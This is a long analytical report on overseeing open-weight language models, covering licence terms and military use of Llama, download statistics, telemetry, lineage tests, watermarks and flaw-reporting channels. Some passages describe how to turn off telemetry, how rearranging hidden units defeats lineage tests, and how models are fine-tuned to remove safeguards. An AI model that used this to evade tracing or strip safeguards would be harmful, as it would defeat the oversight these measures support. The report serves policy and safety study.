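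It is unclear which terms the researchers had accepted. Pomfret and Pang call the model Llama 2 but date it to February 2023, when Meta announced the first LLaMA. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) also links it to Llama 2, yet cites the February 2023 paper and a training set of one trillion tokens. These details fit the first LLaMA better. Meta had offered that model only to approved researchers, so the Chinese team may have used a leaked copy without agreeing to any terms.

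The military value of ChatBIT is uncertain. It beat Vicuna-13B, another model derived from Llama, on tests that compare a model's wording with reference answers. Reuters could not confirm its capabilities, and the paper did not specify whether anybody had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the amount of training data "a drop in the ocean". Cheung describes another project, at a state aviation company, that used Llama 2 to plan the jamming of enemy radar and improved scores in a simulation by roughly 25% to 31%. Llama's restrictions, which Cheung calls "paper tigers", did not stop this research.

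Three days after the Reuters report, Clegg (2024) announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was making an exception to allow US defence and national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama. Lockheed Martin was already using it to generate code and analyse data, and Scale AI was adapting it to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meta later extended the exception to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. In September 2025, Kaplan (2025) announced in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* that Meta was adding France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and EU institutions. Any further additions would follow consultation with the US government.

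### Whether the terms work as norms

If developers can seldom enforce their terms in court, the best remaining argument for having terms is that they influence behaviour anyway. Chae and colleagues argue that use policies can create shared expectations. Platforms and users could act without a court ruling on whether weights are copyrightable. Platforms could make users acknowledge a policy before they download a model, give well-documented models more prominence, and remove models that people repeatedly misuse. Users could report obvious violations.

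The Llama exceptions give this argument some support. Meta thought it worth announcing that American contractors could use the model. A company such as Lockheed Martin has lawyers, and it has a reputation and other contracts to protect, so it has good reason to want permission even if a court might never enforce the ban. The PLA researchers had no comparable reason to care what Meta thought. The exceptions also make it harder to present the ban as a general norm against military AI, because in practice Meta decides which armed forces may use Llama, with advice from the US government.

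People also have to know about a norm before it can influence them. A policy is mentioned for only 21.2% of the most popular models, and restrictions disappear from many derivatives after a single step, so many users will not know what the developer wanted. The policies differ too. DeepSeek's forbids military use, Google's policy for Gemma covers sexually explicit content, and the licence for Stable Diffusion restricts medical and legal uses. Even a well-intentioned user who combines several models may have trouble working out what is forbidden.

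Evidence that guidance or use terms reduce misuse is still lacking. Chae and colleagues list this as an open question and suggest comparing misuse rates between models with better and worse documentation. That would be difficult, partly because researchers cannot see most misuse of downloaded models. For now, it seems reasonable to expect use terms to have some effect on established companies and careful developers, but almost none on anyone who already intends to cause harm.

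Use terms mostly burden the people who take them seriously. Henderson and Lemley argue that broad restrictions can discourage good-faith research and competition. A university may hesitate to test whether a model produces hate speech if the policy forbids generating it, but a propagandist will ignore the policy. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to prohibit. A law could bind people who received the weights from a friend and never saw the developer's terms, but the authorities would still need a way to find out what those people were doing.

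## What can be learned about use after the download

Acting on a breach of the terms or the law requires finding out what people are doing with the model. The available evidence varies widely in how directly it shows this. A download count shows only that a computer requested a file. Telemetry, the reports that some programs send back to their makers, can show that a copy is running. Tests that recognise copies and derivatives show where a model has gone. Companies that serve open models to customers can log the requests, but these logs don't cover people who run the weights on their own machines.

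### Download counts

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the platform counts downloads on its own servers and collects nothing extra from the user. It counts only requests for a "query file" chosen for each type of model, by default a small settings file called config.json, because a large model may consist of dozens of files and counting them all would inflate the total. Each request for the query file adds one download, even if it is only for details of the file. A program checking whether its stored copy is up to date can therefore add a download without fetching the model.

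The method can also miss real downloads. Someone who fetches only the weights and not the query file may add nothing to the count, according to a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* Hugging Face counts every file in GGUF, a format popular for compressed models, so a user who copies a repository holding ten compressed versions adds ten downloads. For datasets, by contrast, it counts everything one IP address fetches within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*.

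*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracked about 1,500 leading open language models, warns that bots, repeated downloads and automated software tests further inflate the totals, particularly for small models. A company that downloads a small model again every time a programmer changes some code could add hundreds of downloads a day without anyone using the model. In February 2026, six small Qwen models together had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the tracked models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI and Mistral.

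Across the platform as a whole, models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date among models of known size, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. The largest models, which raise the most concern about misuse, are therefore a tiny part of the download data.

Hugging Face can identify some of the automated traffic because requests made through its Python library carry a tag naming the coding agent that sent them, such as Claude Code or Codex. It publishes each agent's monthly share of this traffic. In June 2026, more than a third fell under "unknown". Even a correct tag doesn't show what someone wanted a model for.

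The platform's download count excludes copies obtained elsewhere. Cloud companies keep their own stored copies, and many users in China download from ModelScope instead. The platform also receives no data about anything that happens offline.

Researchers can clean download data to some extent. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. Lambert and Brand removed abnormal daily spikes from their older data, but still found a jump in new derivatives in June 2024, which they attributed mostly to spam. When Wu and colleagues studied what makes models popular, they repeated their analysis without the 670 most-downloaded models, and the results hardly changed. Such cleaning removes repeated requests but cannot restore copies that the platform never counted. Longpre and colleagues still consider downloads by far the most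 reliable measure of adoption available. That seems fair for ranking models by popularity, but researchers can learn little from downloads about how much people use the models.

A developer can pay for more detail. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a dashboard that shows organisations on paid plans their daily downloads, uncorrected for repeat users. Customers on the most expensive plan can buy a log of individual requests. Each entry gives the time, country, region and software used, and a scrambled version of the user's account number or internet address. The developer can count separate downloaders but cannot turn the scrambled codes back into names. Hugging Face provides no way to match the codes with a gated model's list of approved users, although if the list is short, the developer might be able to guess who made a request from its time and region.

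### Telemetry from software that runs models

vLLM, a program that many companies use to serve open models, collects usage data by default. The example record in vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* contains:

- a random identifier and the time
- the cloud company, in this case Google
- the processors and memory, including two Nvidia L4 graphics processors
- the version of vLLM and some of its settings
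- the model's architecture, meaning its general design

The record has no prompts, answers or user names. It doesn't identify the exact model either, because a model and a version of it fine-tuned to remove refusals normally have the same architecture. The vLLM team collects the data to learn which hardware and models to support, and publishes part of the data. The model's developer gets no private report.

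Hugging Face's tools also collect little. Its TRL library, which people use to fine-tune models, sends one message each time somebody sets up a training run. Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection* lists the message's contents, such as the training method, the type of graphics processor and a broad architecture like "llama" or "qwen3". TRL reports an unfamiliar architecture only as "other" and leaves out the names of models and datasets. The server also receives the sender's internet address, as with any web request. Together, the message and address would show that somebody at a certain address was fine-tuning a Llama-type model, but not whether they were teaching it Welsh or removing its safeguards.

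Another Hugging Face program, Text Generation Inference, comes a little closer to measuring use, because its reports could show how long a copy has been running. According to Hugging Face's *Collection of Usage Statistics*, it sends a report when it starts, when it stops and every 15 minutes in between. It does this only when it runs inside Docker, a tool for packaging software, so anyone who installs it directly sends nothing.

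Users can easily turn off all of this reporting. In vLLM, they can set one of two environment variables (settings that programs read when they start) or create an empty file with a particular name. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* lists a single variable that turns off telemetry in all Hugging Face libraries. A computer with no internet connection sends nothing, and users can delete the reporting code because the programs are open source.

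An opt-out this simple makes telemetry nearly useless for finding deliberate misuse. But removing the opt-out would probably achieve little, since people with something to hide would change the code or use another program, while hospitals and others who run models locally for privacy would have a reason to stop using the software. Telemetry is better suited to its makers' purpose of learning which hardware and designs are common among people who don't mind sharing.

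### Recognising a copy or derivative

When a model turns up on another site or inside a product, its developer may want to know whether it is a copy. To check, the developer can train the original before release to answer a secret phrase in a distinctive way, then send that phrase to the suspected copy. This works even if the developer can reach the suspected copy only through another company's website. Casper and colleagues describe another kind of mark, a faint pattern of noise spread across the weights, which the developer can detect only by examining the files.

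Developers have to plant a mark before releasing a model, and later training can weaken it. The alternative is to compare the models' weights. Every model's weights keep traces of the random numbers they started from, so two models with a common origin resemble each other in ways that separately trained models do not. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for this resemblance that works on models already released without a mark.

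Their test relies on the order of a model's hidden units. Each layer contains thousands of these units, which respond to different patterns in the input. The order is arbitrary, so unit 1 in one model doesn't particularly resemble unit 1 in a model trained separately. Fine-tuning changes the weights but normally leaves every unit in its place, so unit 1 in a derivative still resembles unit 1 in the original.

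The test compares model A with model B as follows:

1. Take the table of weights leading into the hidden units of one layer. Each of its *h* rows belongs to one unit.
2. Compare every row in A with every row in B using cosine similarity, which is 1 for rows that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones.
3. Pair the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Call the unit in B that matches unit *i* in A π(*i*).
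4. Calculate how well the pairs preserve the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

   *r* = 1 − 6 Σ(π(*i*) − *i*)² / (*h*(*h*² − 1))

5. Convert *r* to *t* = *r*√((*h* − 2)/(1 − *r*²)). The t-distribution with *h* − 2 degrees of freedom then gives a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the models were independent.
6. Repeat for all *L* layers and combine the p-values with Fisher's method. This adds up their logarithms to get *X* = −2 Σ ln *p*, and compares *X* with the chi-squared distribution with 2*L* degrees of freedom.

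Suppose a layer has only five units, and units 1 to 5 in A match units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 in B. Only the last two are swapped, so the squared differences add up to 2 and *r* is 0.9. The p-value is about 0.019. If a second layer gives the same result, the combined p-value falls to about 0.003. If the matches were instead 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, *r* would be −0.3 and the p-value about 0.69, which is no evidence of a connection. Real layers have thousands of units, so the evidence for a true derivative becomes very strong.

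Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for a computer's standard number format. One of the related models, Llemma, had gone through further training on 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2's original training. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2. It correctly classified two models as unrelated when the researchers had trained them on the same data from different random starting points.

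Simple comparisons of outputs were much less reliable. Although Meta built Code Llama from Llama 2, Code Llama's next-token predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of some independently trained models did.

The basic test works only if both models have the same architecture, and somebody can defeat it by rearranging the hidden units, which doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second version that makes two separate matchings from each layer's internal activity and checks whether they agree. It still recognised a derivative after the researchers replaced any one of the derivative's 32 main processing blocks with a newly trained one. It also identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. However, this version has no mathematically guaranteed false-positive rate.

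Neither version is meant to detect distillation, in which somebody trains a new model on another model's answers. Zhu and colleagues count the new model as independent because it has its own random starting point. A developer worried about a rival imitating its model would need different evidence.

A match also doesn't show which model came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a third model from the same family to the comparison. Measured from the parent, the changes that produced two different children usually point in unrelated directions. But measured from one of the children, the changes needed to reach the parent and the sibling point in similar directions, because both start by undoing that child's own training. The method used this difference to identify the parent correctly in 95.3% of decisions across 176 models. Its answers were checked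 against what uploaders had declared on Hugging Face, and some of those declarations may be wrong.

Knowing which model was derived from which matters in disputes over credit as well as misuse. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who falsely presents a model as the parent of another person's successful one. The method checks whether the difference between the two sets of weights accounts for the knowledge that was lost or changed in the child model. It assumes that a trusted authority holds evidence from the original developer and can obtain the suspect's weights, through a court if necessary. This process might suit a lawsuit between companies, but it is far too slow for screening a platform.

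### Watermarks in outputs

One common way to watermark text is to slightly change how the software chooses each word, leaving a pattern that a detector can recognise. A company that hosts a model can apply this to every answer, but a person running the weights can use software without it. Tse and colleagues therefore regard labels on the outputs of open-weight models as unenforceable.

Some researchers have tried to train the watermark into the weights instead. Casper and colleagues cite evaluations in which compression, fine-tuning, merging or pruning could make current watermarks undetectable. Most people make these changes for reasons unrelated to the watermark, so they may remove it unintentionally. A surviving watermark can link a fake news article to a model, but not to the person who requested the article.

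### False matches among millions of models

A test that works well on 210 pairs can still produce an unmanageable number of errors on a whole platform. Hugging Face now has more than three million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). If a developer tested all of them for descent from its own model, with a false-positive rate of 1%, it would get about 30,000 false matches. If 1,000 of the models really were undeclared derivatives and the test found them all, only about one in 31 flagged models would be an undeclared derivative.

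More accurate tests exist. Li and colleagues tried one by Nikolic and others that compares models' outputs. The precision and recall they report imply that it found 146 of 160 related pairs and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. At that rate, checking one model against three million unrelated models would still produce about 1,250 false matches. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, because a single error is too little evidence to estimate the rate precisely.

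The basic test by Zhu and colleagues has an advantage here because a developer could accept only p-values below one in a billion and expect practically no false matches in three million comparisons. Ordinary derivatives would still easily meet that threshold, but the test could miss models with a different architecture or rearranged units. The sturdier version would catch more of these, but Zhu and colleagues checked its false-positive rate on only 141 independent pairs, too few to establish a rate of one in a billion.

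Searching also takes a lot of computing. Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping the family relationships across a platform would need millions of comparisons with current methods, and merged models with several parents remain an unsolved problem. 华尔街见闻 reports that the number of model repositories grew from 2.43 to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, or by about 2,500 a day. At that pace, a 1% false-positive rate would produce roughly 25 false alarms a day for each model that a developer wanted to trace.

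Testing only the most downloaded models would reduce the work. About 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. Searching those 44,000 or so would produce about 440 false matches at the 1% rate, few enough for a small team to check by hand. This would be a sensible way to look for widely used derivatives that have lost their licence terms, but it would probably miss a dangerous model that its maker had shared with only a few people.

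The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* is cautiously positive about methods for tracing models. It accepts that people can evade these methods with some effort, but compares them to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which is useful even though some criminals wear gloves. The institute expects the main obstacle to be building the methods into the platforms that distribute models. Developers do not seem to be pressing for this, at least publicly, since none of the documents that Casper and colleagues reviewed for 16 open models mentioned tracing.

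### What hosts and cloud companies can see

A hosting platform has every uploaded file and knows which account uploaded it. It can automatically scan files for malicious code, and search model names and descriptions for signs of a forbidden purpose. Finding out how a model behaves is harder, because somebody has to run it. Casper and colleagues report that platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards. Lineage tests could help a platform that has found one forbidden model look for close relatives under other names.

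The UK institute thinks removing a model can slow its spread even when copies already exist. It also suggests replacing the withdrawn model with a safer version so that the old one becomes obsolete sooner. This is more likely to work on people who want the best available model than on those who want the old one because of its flaw.

Companies that serve open models have much better information about how the models are used, because they can log requests as OpenAI does for its own models. Outsiders mostly get totals. For example, 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that open models handled almost a third of the AI requests on Vercel, a platform for building websites and apps, in June 2026.

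These totals can differ sharply from download counts. Lambert and Brand used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to companies running the models. Meta's share of the text processed by open models there fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, yet people continued to download Llama and make new derivatives of it. The share was zero partly because the data covers only the ten most-used open models each month. Lambert and Brand find broadly the same trends across the various measures, but judging how much a single model is used from its downloads could be badly misleading.

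Companies that serve open models could sort a sample of requests by subject and publish the results without names. This would help show whether customers were writing software or phishing emails, which can't be determined from the amount of text a model processed. It might be the best available evidence of what people do with open models, but it would leave out private copies, which people with harmful plans have good reason to use.

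Cloud companies that rent out general-purpose computers usually know less. They know their customers' payment details and what hardware they use, but do not normally inspect what runs on it. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs. Such a rule could reveal someone training a powerful model from scratch, but would be much less likely to reveal misuse of an existing one, because running a model or removing its safeguards can take so little computing that it looks like ordinary work.

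Governments face the same problem when they try to restrict who gets a model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Controls can be disruptive even when a company keeps the weights on its own servers. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

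Once people have downloaded open weights, no one can centrally cut off their access. A government could act before publication, or put duties on companies that serve the model or rent out the hardware, since these companies can check their customers and refuse them service. A control on the file would have to reach everyone who already has a copy. Even a control on serving companies would push some users to run the model on private machines.

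### Hosted models and user communities as indirect evidence

A developer that cannot see how its open model is used can still learn from abuse of a comparable hosted one. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. The developer of an open model that later reaches similar ability has good reason to test it for the same kind of attack. The closest comparison is a hosted copy of the open model itself, such as the one Z.ai runs for GLM-5.3, because it has the same skills and weaknesses.

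People choose between hosted and local models for reasons connected to how they plan to use them. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied this choice on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run open models themselves. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025 and used software to group the posts by topic. They selected the posts with the most comments from the relevant topics, then closely analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments.

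Forum members gave several reasons for running models locally:

- They wanted to keep their data private.
- They wanted a model that a company could not change or withdraw.
- They were tired of refusals that they saw as censorship.
- They enjoyed experimenting.

The difficulty of setting up the software put some people off, as did the better performance of closed models.

None of these reasons is necessarily suspicious, since refusals may annoy novelists as much as criminals. But the first and third suggest that hosted logs are missing the requests that people consider most private or expect a company to block. Estimates of an open model's misuse based on those logs would therefore probably be too low.

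The forum also gives an incomplete picture of use. Its members like discussing their projects in public, and choosing the busiest threads favours topics that many people have opinions about. Businesses with confidential projects are unlikely to describe them on Reddit, and criminals are even less likely to describe theirs. Lee and colleagues left out deleted posts to protect users' privacy, which may have removed some revealing material. One researcher did all the coding, although the team discussed the results. The study is good evidence about enthusiasts' motives, and a developer could use it to find needs and complaints that don't show up in download counts, but it cannot show how common harmful use is.

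### Model, user or purpose

An investigator may need to know which model somebody used, who they are and what they were trying to do. Few sources help with more than one of these.

| Evidence | Which model? | Which user? | What purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download counts and logs | Yes | Scrambled codes at most | No |
| Telemetry | Usually only the architecture | Possibly an internet address | No |
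| Lineage tests and planted responses | Yes, or a close relative | No | No |
| Unique mark in each user's copy | Yes | The original recipient | No |
| Output watermark | Yes, if it survives | No | Only what the output suggests |
| Hosting platform's records | Yes | The uploader's account | Sometimes, from the description |
| Serving company's logs | Yes | The customer's account | Often |
| Cloud customer checks | Seldom | Yes | Seldom |
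| Abuse of hosted models | A comparable one | Not the open model's users | Often, for the hosted model |
| Community studies | Often | Usually a pseudonym | What people choose to say |

Combining sources works best when people act in public. If someone uploads a model built to write malware, a lineage test can identify the original model, the platform can identify the account, and the description may reveal the purpose. If the same person keeps the model on a laptop with telemetry off, investigators may have no evidence until they seize the laptop or a victim reports an attack.

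## Reporting channels for flaws and adverse events

When people run a model on their own machines, its developer usually learns of a problem only if somebody reports it. That person may be a researcher who found a fault while testing or someone who has already suffered harm.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviour that could let an AI system breach a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The policy may be unwritten, and the flaw need not have hurt anyone. An incident is an event that has led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. Some databases also accept near misses.

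Flaws and incidents can each occur without the other. For example, if a fraudster uses a voice-cloning model to imitate somebody's daughter, the model may be working exactly as its developer intended. An incident report can still warn other people about the fraud, but the developer may have no flaw to fix.

### From discovery to publication

Suppose a software supplier fine-tunes an open-weight model to summarise prescriptions for hospitals. The model occasionally writes "milligrams" where the prescription has "micrograms", which makes the dose 1,000 times too large. Either a flaw report or an adverse event report could reveal the fault.

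| Stage | Flaw report | Incident report |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A researcher tests invented prescriptions and sees the wrong unit | A pharmacist spots a dangerous dose after a patient falls ill |
| Filing | The researcher privately sends the supplier the prompts and outputs | The hospital tells the supplier, and perhaps a regulator or a public database |
| Triage | Staff look for duplicate reports and judge how serious the fault is | Staff first decide whether hospitals should stop using the model |
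| Reproduction | Staff run the same prompts on the same weights | Investigators work out what the model received and what people did with its answer |
| Notification | The supplier alerts its customers and anyone else whose model may have the fault | Hospitals also look for other patients who may have received a wrong dose |
| Repair | The supplier corrects the weights or adds a separate check on units | The supplier does the same, and the hospital treats the patient and corrects its records |
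| Publication | The researcher publishes the details after the repair or an agreed deadline | The hospital or a database publishes an account that protects the patient's privacy |

Incidents are usually harder to reproduce. The hospital may not have kept the original prompt, or a nurse may have misread a correct summary. If investigators find that the model was at fault, they can also file a flaw report.

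Staff should also try the same prompts on the original model. If it makes the same mistake, its developer and the makers of its other derivatives need to know. If it gets the units right, the fault probably came from the supplier's fine-tuning.

Open weights have an advantage when a complaint is investigated. Anyone who keeps a copy can test the same version years later, whereas a company can change a hosted model before the investigation begins.

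### What a useful report contains

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which model and version failed, how the user accessed it, and where the user was, since local laws differ. Most existing forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to a free-text box. A report about an open model needs more detail because the developer has no logs to consult.

| Field | Why it matters for an open model |
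|---|---|
| Exact version, ideally with a hash of the weight files | An uploader can replace files without changing the model's name |
| Derivative, its maker and the original model | The fault may come from any of the people who adapted it |
| Compression and other changes | A compressed copy can fail where the full model does not |
| Settings, system prompt and the program that ran the model | The same weights can give different answers under different settings |
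| Host, or the reporter's own machine | A host may have logs and can replace the model for all its customers |
| Prompts, outputs and steps to reproduce the problem | Only the reporter may have them |
| How many attempts failed, and out of how many | Answers vary from one attempt to the next |
| What the model should have done | The reader may not know the intended use |
| What harm occurred, when and to whom | Recipients need this to judge urgency |
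| Who else knows, and any plans to publish | Other affected parties may need a warning first |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The number of attempts matters because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the prescription model gets the unit wrong 3% of the time, a developer who tries a prompt ten times has a 74% chance of seeing no error and might dismiss the report.

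Few reporters could fill in every field. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and found that researchers wanted short forms, while the people who receive reports wanted long ones. Some academics doubted that a reporter could know whether the training data or the system prompt had caused a problem. It seems better to make such fields optional and accept "unknown" as an answer than to lose the report.

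Reports of sexual images of children need separate treatment because possessing the evidence can be a crime. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this in its form, although Google sends researchers to a separate page for illegal content. The lack of guidance in most of these forms is a serious gap for open image models.

### Device reports in medicine

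The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports about medical devices in a database called MAUDE. The law requires manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals to report certain events. For manufacturers, these include deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) matched 823 AI-enabled devices to 943 reports in the database from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood-glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%).

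Babic and colleagues write that more than 98% of the reports concern fewer than five devices. Their breakdown doesn't support a figure that high, since the four largest product categories make up 82%, but it still shows that most reports concern very few products. The makers of those products may report more diligently, so the products aren't necessarily the most dangerous. The database also doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

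The system works best for malfunctions that someone can recognise in a single case. For example, one platform for monitoring patients had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people. Neither failure caused severe harm, but a regulator who read the reports would have good reason to investigate. Someone who only counted reports would probably overlook the product.

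Some failures are visible only across many patients. Babic and colleagues imagine a program that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The program is badly wrong, but no single result proves it, because any healthy patient could be one of the 20% expected not to have the disease. The program has not malfunctioned in the usual sense, so its users have nothing obvious to report. Doctors who find a tool useless may also stop looking at it instead of reporting the problem.

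All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, 32% lacked its date, and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. Both reports classified as deaths described patients whose deaths had no apparent connection with the device. Another report attributed a missed disease on a heart scan to the device, but the manufacturer traced the mistake to a human analyst.

Recalls are another sign that the reports miss problems. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of the AI devices cleared by July 2023 had reported adverse events, while 5.8% had a recall, so at least a few recalled devices had no reported event.

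All this comes from a system with legal duties, known manufacturers and devices that carry a product code. A voluntary channel for open models would start with none of these, so its reports would probably be even less complete.

### Deadlines and legal protection in computer security

Security researchers use a practice called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in software reports it privately to the maker and withholds the details from the public, so that the maker can fix it before attackers learn about it. A deadline discourages the maker from delaying the fix.

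Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to release a patch. If they meet the deadline, the team allows another 30 days for users to install it. Willis (2025), who announced a change to this policy, describes a delay that the deadlines had not eliminated, the "upstream patch gap". The maker of a component may have a patch ready, but users can't get it until the companies that build the component into their products add the patch.

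Google's Project Zero now publishes a notice about a week after it reports a vulnerability. The notice gives the recipient, product and deadline, but leaves out technical details that could help attackers. Companies that use the product then know that a fix may be coming. The scheme began as a trial and was still running in November 2026, when Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed reports sent to Apple on 30 October with a deadline of 28 January.

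Open models have a similar gap between the original and its derivatives. If the fault came from the original model, an early notice could help the prescription supplier, but only if the supplier was watching for one. Unlike a phone company, which normally knows whose chips it buys, the maker of a merged model may not know every model that went into it.

Researchers also need some assurance that their work won't get them sued or prosecuted. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding flaws, welcomes the policy but says it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Someone testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous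 medical advice, for instance, may not be doing security research.

HackerOne (2026) introduced a voluntary safe harbour for good-faith AI research in January. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over such research, to waive some restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties make claims against them. These promises cover only AI systems the company owns or controls.

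It is unclear how much the safe harbour helps people who test open models. A researcher who runs a downloaded copy at home isn't breaking into anyone's computer, so anti-hacking laws are less of a concern. The licence's terms of use may be a bigger concern. The original developer could promise not to enforce those terms against researchers, but that promise would not bind a company that had added its own terms to a derivative model.

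### The 2025 proposal for sharing reports

*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes harm reporting in AI as ad hoc and argues for extending coordinated disclosure beyond security weaknesses. Organisers tried this kind of process with hundreds of testers at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where an independent panel settled disputes over the reports.

In March 2025, a larger group of 34 authors published a fuller plan, which Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Outside researchers would file a standard report describing the system, the flaw, the policy it violates and how to reproduce it. For problems in a model's outputs, the report would include how often they appear.

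Under the group's proposal, developers would set up a proper reporting programme instead of just publishing an email address, and would accept anonymous reports. They would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, and would consider rewarding people who report safety flaws as well as security flaws. The group offers legal wording that companies could adopt.

The most ambitious idea is a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to everyone who needs it, which could include suppliers of training data, developers, hosting platforms, app makers and government agencies. The centre would publish reports after a delay and set a suitable delay for sensitive ones. Its main purpose is to deal with flaws that several models share, since an attack on one model often works on others. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) says that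 without such a centre, people usually either emailed a developer privately and heard nothing more, or posted the flaw on social media.

The centre is probably the most valuable part of the plan for open models. A hospital that discovers a wrong dose can contact its supplier, but has no practical way to find everyone else who adapted the same original model. A central body could at least keep a list of contacts. But it would need money and technical staff, and companies would have to trust it with details of unrepaired flaws that rivals or attackers would like to see.

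Some members of the group have since built part of the system, launching FLARE-AI in July 2026. It is a web form for reporting flaws and incidents in any general-purpose AI system. It starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether harm has occurred, whether someone could exploit the flaw deliberately, and whether it involves sexual material of children. If it does, the form directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the material. Otherwise, it asks for six required details and up to about 30 in all.

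FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read, then suggests recipients based on the models named. The reporter decides who gets the report. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy, which protects details of unfixed flaws from theft but means that another organisation has to compare reports to find patterns.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that reporting a flaw separately to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. A single form for all of them would be a clear improvement, but at launch their reporting system, FLARE-AI, could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them.

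Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also leave to future work the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuning. If a reporter names a well-known model, FLARE-AI can suggest its developer, but it cannot yet identify which of thousands of derivatives share the flaw.

### Forms, discussion pages and databases

For now, people have to choose among reporting channels with very different rules. The figures below come from a survey by Longpre and colleagues, who checked the reporting forms between July 2025 and January 2026. CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates the repair of security weaknesses, and MITRE ATLAS collects reports about attacks on AI systems.

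| Channel | Systems covered | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security form | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | No |
| OpenAI content form | OpenAI's | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| Anthropic security form | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

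Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a vulnerability. Only 18% mentioned AI security in their policies. Attacks that copy a model were in scope 90% of the time, but jailbreaks only 27% and hallucinations 17%. Most of the public incidents in the study concerned unsafe content, so companies may turn away reports of the problems that people outside security are most likely to notice.

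The sample came from lists of commercial products, so it would have missed most of the hobbyists and small research groups who publish derivatives, and they are less likely to have staff to handle reports.

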